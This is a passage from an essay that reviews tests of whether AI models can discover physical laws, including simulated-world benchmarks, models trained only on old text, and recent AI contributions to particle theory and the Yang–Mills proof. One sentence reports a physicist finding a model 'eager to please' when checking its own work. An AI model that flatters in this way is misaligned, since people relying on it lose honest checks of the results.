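Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, leave the model to work out what matters. They wrote 22 worlds of moving particles and published 11 of them. The published worlds are two-dimensional, so force spreads out over a circle instead of a sphere, and the simplest law of gravity weakens as 1/*r* instead of 1/*r*². One world has a force that fades exponentially with distance. In another, everything drifts in a preferred direction, and a third contains invisible particles.

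The model has up to 16 rounds. In each round it can place particles and choose their starting speeds and the times of measurement. It then receives their paths, with about 5 per cent noise. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the constants. At the end it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, it needs at least 9 out of 10 for the explanation and a squared prediction error below 10 per cent of the natural spread in the paths. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation using a scheme that people wrote for each world.

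Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, five times in each world. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
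| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Four of the other five models never passed a world.

If every world were equally hard for Opus 4.7, five independent attempts at 26.4 per cent each would give it at least one pass in

1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ ≈ 78 per cent

of worlds. It passed only half of them, so its failures are concentrated in particular worlds. Most of these have latent structure, meaning features that affect the data without being directly visible in them.

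One such world contains 30 fixed particles that look alike but belong to three kinds. Two kinds attract, one three times as strongly as the other, and the third repels. In all ten of their runs, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 submitted a law that gave every particle the same strength. In two of those runs, Opus had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but then dismissed the pattern as overfitting, the mistake of fitting a theory to noise.

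In the world with invisible matter, 10 hidden particles add to the pull of 20 visible ones, but no model proposed hidden particles in any run. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. Le Verrier proposed unseen matter to explain a much smaller discrepancy. Opus 4.7 must have encountered the idea of dark matter many times in training, but it did not apply the idea to this measurement.

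Other failures have less to do with finding the law. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the right law in four of its five runs but still failed, because its programs went wrong when a particle passed straight through the centre of attraction. The pass rates therefore somewhat understate how often the best models find the law.

### Choosing what to measure

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which a random procedure, rather than the model, placed the particles, while the model still saw the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose their own experiments. Open models, which anyone can download, did about equally well either way. Opus 4.7 kept improving up to the full 16 rounds. GPT-5.5 was ahead when there were few rounds, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth, although its predictions kept getting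 more accurate.

Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the same world show how much the choice matters. The force there switches between attraction and repulsion. With the source's strength written as *p*₁ and the moving particle's inertia as *p*₂, the acceleration towards the source is

*a* ≈ 0.8 (*p*₁/*p*₂) cos(π*t*/2)/*r*

In the successful run, the model saw the velocities oscillate, measured over a longer period and found the law after four rounds. In the other run, it guessed a 1/*r* force that does not change with time, then measured over shorter and shorter periods. The true force weakens by less than 5 per cent during the first 0.2 units of time, so measurements that short fit the wrong law almost as well as the right one, and thousands more of them would have helped very little.

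*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much the choice of observations matters. In its simulations two stars orbit each other, and a model can observe their positions at up to 100 moments it chooses. One task is to find how close the stars come on a very elongated orbit, where they spend only 0.2 per cent of the time near their closest approach. Of 100 evenly spaced observations, an average of 0.2 fall in that period, and the estimate is 70 per cent off. An expert who uses earlier observations to plan each new one can get within 2 per cent with only 50.

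Better reasoning can therefore substitute for more data, at least when the reasoner chooses what to observe. Yudkowsky's superintelligence receives three webcam frames and cannot choose what they show.

The models that Koblischke and colleagues tested planned badly. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 49.4 per cent of tasks with up to 100 observations and 73.9 per cent with all the data. The real gap is probably wider, because the marking allowed larger errors when observations were limited. On average o4-mini used only 33 of its 100 observations, and GPT-4o only 12. They tended to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer. GPT-4o just assumed a mass for the stars, such as one gram, in a third of its wrong solutions.

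In some of the simulations, gravity is altered so that the force weakens as 1/*r*^(2+α), and the task is to find α. Given all the data, o4-mini found α repeatedly, even though the altered law rarely appears in textbooks. When limited to 100 observations, it could not do so reliably. An expert got within 1.7 per cent of α using only 70, so 100 observations were enough, and o4-mini failed to collect the information it needed.

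Observations in Gravity-Bench are exact, whereas real observations always contain some error. *MaD Physics* (2026) is closer to real laboratory work because a model must weigh the quality of an observation against the resources it requires. It covers three areas of physics.

### Good predictions from a wrong law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on planetary motion until it predicted orbits very accurately. Then they gave it a small amount of information about forces, from which a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have been able to predict the other forces. Its predictions were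 wrong, and when they used a program to find a formula for the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this happened even with as many as 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data) to learn from. It seeks an explanation in the network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some patterns over others. A plausible reason is that a network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the ellipse without representing force. Solomonoff's theorem also covers only predictions, but his reasoner favours short programs, whereas nothing in this network's training directly rewarded a short law. The result concerns one way of training a network, so it doesn't rule out a language model finding a force law by writing down hypotheses and testing them.

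GPT-5.5 was the best predictor in DiscoverPhysics but not the best explainer. On the 11 published worlds, it met the standard for prediction in 35 of 55 runs, compared with 25 for Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 4.7 passed more often over all 22 worlds, presumably because more of its explanations met the standard. The two models' average explanation scores were close, at 0.61 and 0.59, each with an uncertainty of 0.03.

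Wiemann and colleagues also had Opus 4.7 sort the failures in prediction by their main cause. In nine of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, the model never considered the right kind of law. Opus 4.7's own 30 failures had a different most common cause: in eight of them, its experiments could not separate the competing hypotheses. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that having one of the two models do the sorting is a weakness.

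Some of the gap between prediction and explanation may come from the marking. One of the published worlds has a force based on a fractional Laplacian, an unusual mathematical rule for how a source produces a field. Qwen3.5 proposed a plain inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional rule. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian with a power of one half produces an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/2π, or about 0.159. If Wiemann and colleagues used that power, as the fit suggests, Qwen3.5 had found the right force, and no experiment available to it could have shown that its description was worse than theirs. The judge was less strict in a world with expanding space, where it gave Opus 4.7 full marks for the right formula even though the answer didn't mention expansion.

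### Noticing that something is odd

In all these experiments, the model is told that there is a law to find. Physicists often have no such hint, as when Anderson and Neddermeyer came across the muon. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice something odd without being prompted. Its system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that the model can push, throw, pick up and combine with apparatus of its own design. The opening instruction is "Explore freely and report what you learn."

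One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has a single altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, a ball copies a different ball's launch 12 seconds later. A report counts as a discovery only if it identifies the law, including when it applies and to which objects, and if the model's experiments support every claim. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges whether a report meets these criteria.

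OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered scenes. The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, made none.

Astra did best when it had to choose between explanations. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball both changed colour when they collided. Either the balls swapped colours, or each collision flipped red to blue and blue to red. Repeating the collision could not settle this, because both hypotheses predict the same result, so Astra collided two red balls instead. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

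Astra usually failed because the law it proposed was incomplete. The judge accepted the evidence in 97.6 per cent of its reports but found the law correct in only 19.0 per cent. In one report, Astra established that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether other red balls would do the same. This result would be an excellent start in real physics, but it scores zero on LongChang.

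Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7 per cent of runs, nearly as often as Astra, but the judge rejected the evidence in all of its reports. The two models thus differed mostly in how well they supported their claims. A second judge would help, because the current judge and the two models with the highest marks for evidence all come from OpenAI.

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for Astra:

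| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told that laws may be altered, and given a clue | 28.6% |
| No ability to build apparatus | 4.8% |
| Up to 500 turns | 14.3% |

Each percentage is based on 42 runs, three in each of the 14 altered scenes. Free exploration led to seven discoveries, guidance to 12, and exploration without apparatus to two. If guidance made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between seven and 12 would occur by chance about three times in ten. If the apparatus made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between seven and two would occur about one time in six. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak.

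We can learn little about the value of more data from the longer, 500-turn limit, because Astra stopped after about 41 turns on average, sometimes with questions unanswered. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after 11. In one scene, Gemini saw a red ball start moving by itself but continued with its planned tests. Astra postponed its planned test to investigate the same motion, and found that a force on the red ball switched off for ten seconds after every push.

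The models were sometimes too ready to see new laws in the scene with ordinary physics. Across all the models, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene (36.1 per cent) for claiming an altered law that wasn't there or explaining ordinary physics without enough support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, and the difference in starting speed could explain the result. All three reports by GLM-5.3 and all three by Kimi K3 failed, while none of Astra's did.

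Yang and colleagues also had Astra design three harder scenes based on mistakes it had made and corrected. Two of them combined several conditions, which made the effects harder to separate. Astra made no discoveries in any of the three, although it found parts of the laws. In one, it recognised that two balls repelled each other but missed that a push switched the repulsion off.

### Small worlds and rising scores

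These tests are designed so that the available experiments can reveal the law. Physicists working on quantum gravity have no assurance that their experiments can do the same. A perfect score would therefore show that a model can find laws when the necessary evidence is available, but it would not show whether physicists can obtain the evidence for the deepest laws.

The worlds are also much simpler than a laboratory. Those in DiscoverPhysics contain at most about 35 particles, and the simulator reports their positions as numbers. The model needs hardly any bridge rule to connect theory to data, because it doesn't have to account for how a camera works or for unknown faults in an instrument. Experiments take seconds and cost almost nothing, whereas physicists waited decades for the Large Hadron Collider.

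People wrote most of the laws, usually by adapting long-standing ideas in physics such as invisible matter, extra dimensions and a preferred direction in space. A model could pass the tests in all 22 worlds by choosing well from known concepts, without inventing one as new as curved spacetime was for gravity in 1912. A simulated world also cannot contain a surprise like the muon unless somebody put it there.

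These systems are also far from the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument. Opus 4.7 did not lack data when it measured a pull 6.7 times too strong and called it noise. Failures like this fit his view that reasoners waste much of their evidence, and suggest that a better model could do more with the same experiments, but they don't show how few experiments would be enough. We also don't know how many of the LongChang test's laws a good physicist would find in 100 turns, because no person took it.

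Scores have been rising so quickly that any figure soon goes out of date. In Gravity-Bench, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 solved 15.5 per cent of tasks with limited observations, and o4-mini, released in April 2025, solved 49.4 per cent. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9 per cent of worlds in one attempt, and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 21.7 per cent. Wiemann and colleagues used the standard settings for the two best models, so more computing time might have raised their scores.

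ARIA, a British government research agency, found a similar rise. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes Albert, a system that divides a scientist's work among several AI agents. For example, one makes the first observations and another proposes theories. ARIA tested Albert with different language models in five virtual worlds whose laws are unlike those on Earth, covering physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal inference. Performance rose sharply with models from the preceding six months, although it varied a lot between worlds and between models. In a separate task about mixing alloys, more elaborate software around the model brought almost no benefit, so the gains seem to come mainly from the models themselves.

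Part of any future rise in DiscoverPhysics scores may have little to do with better science. Researchers already use the 11 published worlds to develop new methods, as in *EvoSCM* (2026), and descriptions of those worlds could end up in the training data of later models. Wiemann and colleagues keep the other 11 private for this reason. They also expect training a model directly on such worlds to raise its score, but warn that the gain might not carry over to scientific discovery in general.

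## Tests of AI on the knowledge available before a discovery

No model can have been trained on a law that researchers have just invented, but an invented law may not be as hard to find as a real one. Researchers can avoid this problem with cut-off models, which are trained only on texts from before a real discovery, by testing whether they reach the same result from the evidence the discoverer had.

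### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that managed this to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he also asked whether an AI that plays Go like a world champion could have invented the game. He thought current systems were still far from that kind of creativity.

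The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cut-off year. A 1911 archive would contain special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's main physical idea for general relativity, published in 1907, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The machine would still have to find the field equations, which took Einstein four more years. A cut-off in early 1907 would make the test much harder because it would exclude the equivalence idea.

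Five researchers published a more formal protocol in May 2026. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The testers explain the problem scientists faced at the time and try not to hint at which facts turned out to be important. The machine can then request experiments. The testers supply any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If a result was out of reach, the machine may propose another way to get the data, which the testers must carry out. The machine passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

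This protocol tests an AI that can request new experiments and observations. It could request photographs of stars near the eclipsed Sun, whereas Einstein had to wait until 1919 for them. To learn how far reasoning can replace data, testers would also have to count the AI's requests and compare them with the experiments that people needed.

### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla made an early attempt in *Machina Mirabilis*, published in March 2026. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on text from before 1900, then prompted it with the observations behind relativity and quantum theory. He reported that it sometimes produced the right sort of idea, for example that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He thought the model was too small to reason properly.

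I would not read much into these answers. Newton had already argued that light consists of particles, so old books contain many sentences like the one about light. Einstein's 1905 theory was testable because it also gave the energy of each particle, which is proportional to the light's frequency.

The prompts also help the model by picking out the relevant evidence. Suppose a physicist in 1900 could have listed 1,000 puzzling results, and the prompt contains only the three that mattered. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from 1,000, so the selection alone gives the model about 27 bits of information that no physicist had at the time.

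*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training text is too recent for a test of relativity, which had been famous for a decade by then, but the model could be tested on some later discoveries, such as Dirac's prediction of the positron in 1931 or the explanation of superconductivity in 1957.

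Talkie is not ready for either. Levine and colleagues gave it a few examples of Python, a programming language created long after its cut-off, and asked it to write new programs. It solved only very simple problems. In its best example, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

The model also contains some information from after its cutoff date. An earlier version identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The current version has picked up details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues filtered its training data for anachronisms. Such leaks can come from a wrongly dated document or a modern editor's footnote. In a test of whether a model can arrive at relativity, a single footnote about curved spacetime might spoil the result.

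*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model whose cut-off is closer to the one Hassabis wants. Its developers check for leaks by asking it about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, including many after the cut-off. This is a sensible check for famous events, but a model could pass it even if its training data contained a stray paragraph on later physics.

Old text is also hard to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books performs only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Transcription errors are presumably worse in equations than in prose. Talkie's texts are also mostly in English, while Einstein and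 many of his colleagues published in German.

Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much stronger models fail most of the tests in simulated worlds. If a model of this size, trained only on text from before the discovery, failed to find general relativity, we would therefore learn very little about what a superintelligence could do with the same archive. So far, researchers have made models capable by training them on huge amounts of modern text, which this test has to exclude.

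### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Researchers could instead try to stop a capable modern model from using knowledge from after the discovery. Telling it to pretend that the year is 1911 does not work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

They could also disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters saw two explanations of the same data and had to pick the one that reinterprets the existing theory. Three cases came from history and two were made up. The model saw each case 12 times with the real names and 12 times with every name replaced:

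| Case | Real names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so over the five cases the model seems to have remembered the answers rather than judged the explanations. Relativity is the exception. The right choice may be easier there, or the model may have recognised the most famous episode in modern physics from its structure alone. If it did recognise the episode, changing the names won't be enough for an Einstein test. Choosing between two explanations is also far easier than inventing one.

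A more drastic method is to remove the knowledge from the model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a result and everything that leads back to it, then testing whether the model can derive the result again using basic axioms and tools. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) applies this method in an experiment on computer algorithms, where a program can check the answer. General relativity would be much harder to delete, because traces of it appear in articles about satellite navigation, black holes, the Big Bang and science fiction.

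Recall also affects tests of ordinary research. *InquiTree* (2026) tested models on research taken from 30 scientific papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its knowledge cut-off. This is consistent with models partly remembering the older papers, though the newer ones might also be harder.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models would fail the Einstein test however much they had read. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. In the diagram, predictions follow logically from the axioms, but the axioms can be reached from experience only by an intuitive jump.

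Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference: induction, which is finding a general rule in many examples; deduction, which is working out what follows from a rule; and abduction, which is inventing a cause to explain something surprising.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because the data were too scarce. A neural network learns by reducing the error in its predictions, and Newton's theory had almost no error to reduce. Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly, and a machine could have explained it with an extra planet, as astronomers did. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because someone must first supply the axioms. Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might even catch the mistakes that delayed Einstein.

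The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, in which a doctor picks the most likely disease from a known list, but not the kind that creates a new concept. Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof who feels no weight, and Zahavy thinks this took a sense of what falling is like. He suggests that AI systems might acquire something similar from world models, simulated environments they can act in.

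His premise about scarce data supports Yudkowsky more than it supports the sceptics. If the data gave no reason to replace Newton's theory, and Einstein replaced it correctly anyway, then he achieved through reasoning what we would normally expect to require data.

But what physicists lacked was anomalies, and they had a great deal of data. Zahavy himself notes that experiments had found gravitational and inertial mass equal to about one part in a billion. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, was also extremely sensitive. It split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths of length *L* = 11 m. With the Earth moving at *v* = 30 km/s, turning the apparatus should have shifted the light waves by

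2*Lv*²/(λ*c*²) ≈ 0.4 of a wavelength

where λ is the wavelength, about 550 nanometres. The real shift was less than a twentieth of this. A measurement that finds nothing can rule out a lot of theories.

Special relativity shows how thought and measurement can share the work. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) argues that people could have reasoned their way to most of it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Assume that the laws of nature are the same for everyone moving steadily, and that space and time are uniform. Speeds *u* and *v* in the same direction must then combine as

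(*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*V*²)

where *V* is a speed that the argument leaves open. If *V* is infinite, this is Newton's rule, and if *V* is the speed of light, it is Einstein's.

Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 experiment can distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. He sent light through flowing water. Light travels through still water at *c*/*n*, with *n* about 1.33, and according to the formula, the flow should change that speed by a fraction 1 − *c*²/(*n*²*V*²) of the water's speed. That fraction is 1 for Newton and 0.44 for Einstein. Michelson and Morley repeated the measurement in 1886 and got 0.434 ± 0.02, which makes *V* equal to *c* to within about 2 per cent. So reasoning could have reduced the question to one unknown number, and a single experiment could have supplied it. Nobody combined the two in this way at the time, and the connection is much easier to see now that we know the answer.

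The claim that the jump needs bodily experience seems to me the weakest part of Zahavy's argument. Weinberg's derivation of the equivalence principle doesn't use Einstein's image of a man falling off a roof, so the principle doesn't depend on the feeling of falling. Ian Leslie, a writer sympathetic to Zahavy, emphasises deep convictions instead. Faraday, for instance, believed that God had made an orderly world, and so looked for unity among the forces. In Bayesian terms, such convictions are strong priors. A machine could have strong priors too, and some of them would be wrong, as some of Einstein's were.

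Zahavy's point about search is better. He argues that a machine looking for compact theories would not necessarily find general relativity, even though it is the more compact theory, because its compactness is visible only at the end, after more complicated equations have been tried and abandoned. This is plausible, but it implies that the obstacle is a lack of good search methods rather than of data or sensations.

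### Prediction without explanation

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, doubt that creativity is what AI lacks. They point to recent results in mathematics, such as the disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, in which an OpenAI model combined methods from two fields. These results don't quite answer Zahavy's argument, because mathematicians had already posed the questions and the axioms were fixed.

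Shalyt and colleagues worry about the direction of AI in physics. People first predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later found principles that explained those laws. AI's best-known contributions have moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON, from the 1970s, searched data for explicit equations, while more recent systems such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast predict very accurately but don't produce laws. Shalyt and colleagues found AI systems that had produced new solutions and formulas, but none that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework.

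They think the missing skill is judging which strange idea deserves years of work. Good physicists seldom write down how they do this, so a model has little to learn from, and its training pushes it towards the field's consensus.

If this trend continues, AI will need more data. Shalyt and colleagues note that networks with physical laws built in can learn from fewer examples and cope better with new situations. Models that only predict do best where data are plentiful, but new fundamental theories have often started where data were sparse or misunderstood.

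Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may partly reflect which problems people have chosen. Physicists already know the laws behind weather and proteins, and want a faster way to calculate. Language models have also started to produce explicit formulas again, including some for particle collisions that Shalyt and colleagues list. However, *EurekaBench* (2026) gives their view some support. It has 26 research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, and experts listed 306 insights that a good solution should lead to. The AI agents predicted the data better than the human scientists had, but fell well short of the scientists on the insights.

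### What a pass would show

If a machine given only text written by 1911 produced general relativity, this would be strong evidence that it can generate a deep hypothesis from what other people have written. It would be much weaker evidence that a machine could reach the same hypothesis from three webcam frames of a falling apple. Talkie's training text contains roughly 8 trillion bits, almost 400,000 times as many as the three frames, and those bits are far more useful. An archive from 1911 would contain Newton's law of gravitation, the speed of light, centuries of astronomical records and the arguments of people who had studied them.

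The machine could also make some progress in choosing between theories, because the archive included Mercury's orbit, which favours general relativity over Nordström's theory. It could also use the measured values of the constants, which were in the archive too. A test based on old knowledge can't show whether the machine could have foreseen a surprise like the muon, unless the testers choose the muon as the discovery.

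Testers should require the machine to give a single theory. If it produced 10,000 candidates and a physicist picked out Einstein's, the physicist would have done an important part of the work. Testers should also end the archive at years when an attractive idea was wrong. A machine with an archive from 1860 might propose Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and one with an archive from 1974 might confidently predict that protons decay within 10³¹ years. Unless we know how often the machine is confidently wrong, we can't tell how far to trust its next theory before experiments have tested it.

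*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes a broader approach in astronomy by giving a model only the literature up to some date, having it propose research questions, and comparing them with what astronomers went on to study. This allows many more trials than testing on a few famous breakthroughs. But astronomers can spend years on a bad idea, so the method measures what the field found interesting rather than what was true. A modern model may also have been trained on the later papers.

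Shalyt and colleagues suggest comparing AI's results on such tests with its record on open problems. If AI could rediscover old theories and find the laws of simulated worlds, but made no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or impossible to test with current experiments. It would take many tests to establish this, because open problems are the ones people have failed to solve, and they may be harder than the ones Einstein solved, even for a machine with all the data it needs.

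## AI in working physics and the supply of new data

Shalyt and colleagues want to use AI's record on open problems in their comparison, but that record hardly existed before 2026. It now includes several results that physicists take seriously, though nearly all are calculations or proofs within existing theories.

### A gluon formula that no collider can test

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.2 had helped find a new formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. A gluon's spin can point along its direction of motion or against it, called positive and negative helicity. According to a textbook argument, the amplitude for one negative gluon and three or more positive ones is zero in the simplest approximation.

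The argument works by counting. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation, which is a vector, while the amplitude is a plain number, so every polarisation has to pair with another vector. The gluons can be described so that any two polarisations give zero when paired. Each polarisation must then pair with a momentum, but the interactions supply at most *n* − 2 momenta.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) identifies an exception to the rule that these amplitudes vanish. The momentum of a massless particle is a product of two pairs of numbers. If the first pairs of all the gluons line up and the second pairs do not, the convenient description breaks down and the amplitude need not vanish. In ordinary spacetime the second pairs line up whenever the first ones do, so the exception requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

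The physicists calculated these amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. For four, the amplitude is

*A* = ½(*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄)

apart from some standard factors. Each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons in its label. If the two products agree, *A* is 1 or −1, and otherwise it is 0. With six gluons there are already 32 terms.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for a special case in which one gluon decays into all the others. It found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, *n*. The formula is a product of *n* − 2 factors, each 0 or 1, with a sign in front. For six gluons, four factors replace the 32 terms. An internal version of the model then arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

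The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). They confirmed that the formula agrees with a standard recursive method for building amplitudes and with Weinberg's theorem on low-energy particles. Two of the five authors work for OpenAI, but anyone in the field can repeat these checks.

A follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravity. In one special case, a 44-term expression for five gravitons simplifies to a product of three short factors. Other theorists have noted the exceptions, for example in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026).

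The equations for gluons, which date from the 1950s, already determined the formula. The formula makes no prediction that a collider could test, because nobody can collide particles in a space with two time dimensions. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist who first encountered these processes about fifteen years earlier, told OpenAI that he had long suspected computers could take over the search for simple formulas.

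### Calculations in days instead of months

In *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes testing whether a model could carry out a whole project. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory using only written instructions. They finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. He found the model tireless but also "eager to please", which is a problem when a model checks its own work.

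By the autumn, models could do much of this without supervision. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for results they had never published, so that no model could have read the answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each problem would take a top physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the 50 problems. When Raju's team gave it the official solutions to the rest, its responses attributed the discrepancies to errors in those solutions, correctly in all but one case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per correct answer.

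Every problem in that set had a definite, known answer. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, Raju thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth studying. In another trial the article describes, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models produced a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

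Some of this work could help experimenters. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) describes algorithms, proposed by language models, that predict the results of particle collisions with less computation. Where theory is less precise than measurement, as it was for the muon's magnetic moment, more efficient calculations can make existing data more useful.

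### Proofs about theories that physicists already trusted

OpenAI's most ambitious claim in physics concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory through approximations, and nobody had proved that an exact version exists in four dimensions. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics requires that proof and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

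On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part. A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* puts the formal proof at about a million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. There is also a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which the committee did not claim to understand fully.

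A computer can check that a theorem follows from its premises, but not that the theorem is the one somebody announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also criticised the lack of proper credit for earlier work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

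The mathematical physicist Peter Woit is much harsher in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He denies that the result settles half of the prize problem. He also attacks OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", pointing out that the construction contains no Higgs field.

Even if all of OpenAI's claims are correct, the proof gives experimenters nothing new to measure. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions matched their data, and Witten doubts that the proof will change how they work. He thinks a proof of the mass gap could help explain why quarks bind together, but he guesses that such a proof is far off.

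The physics in OpenAI's October manuscripts is similar. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists statistical physics and the equations of fluids among the subjects. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions a formula for spin glasses, a type of magnetic material. These results are theorems about what a mathematical model of a magnet or a fluid implies, and they don't show whether a real magnet behaves like the model.

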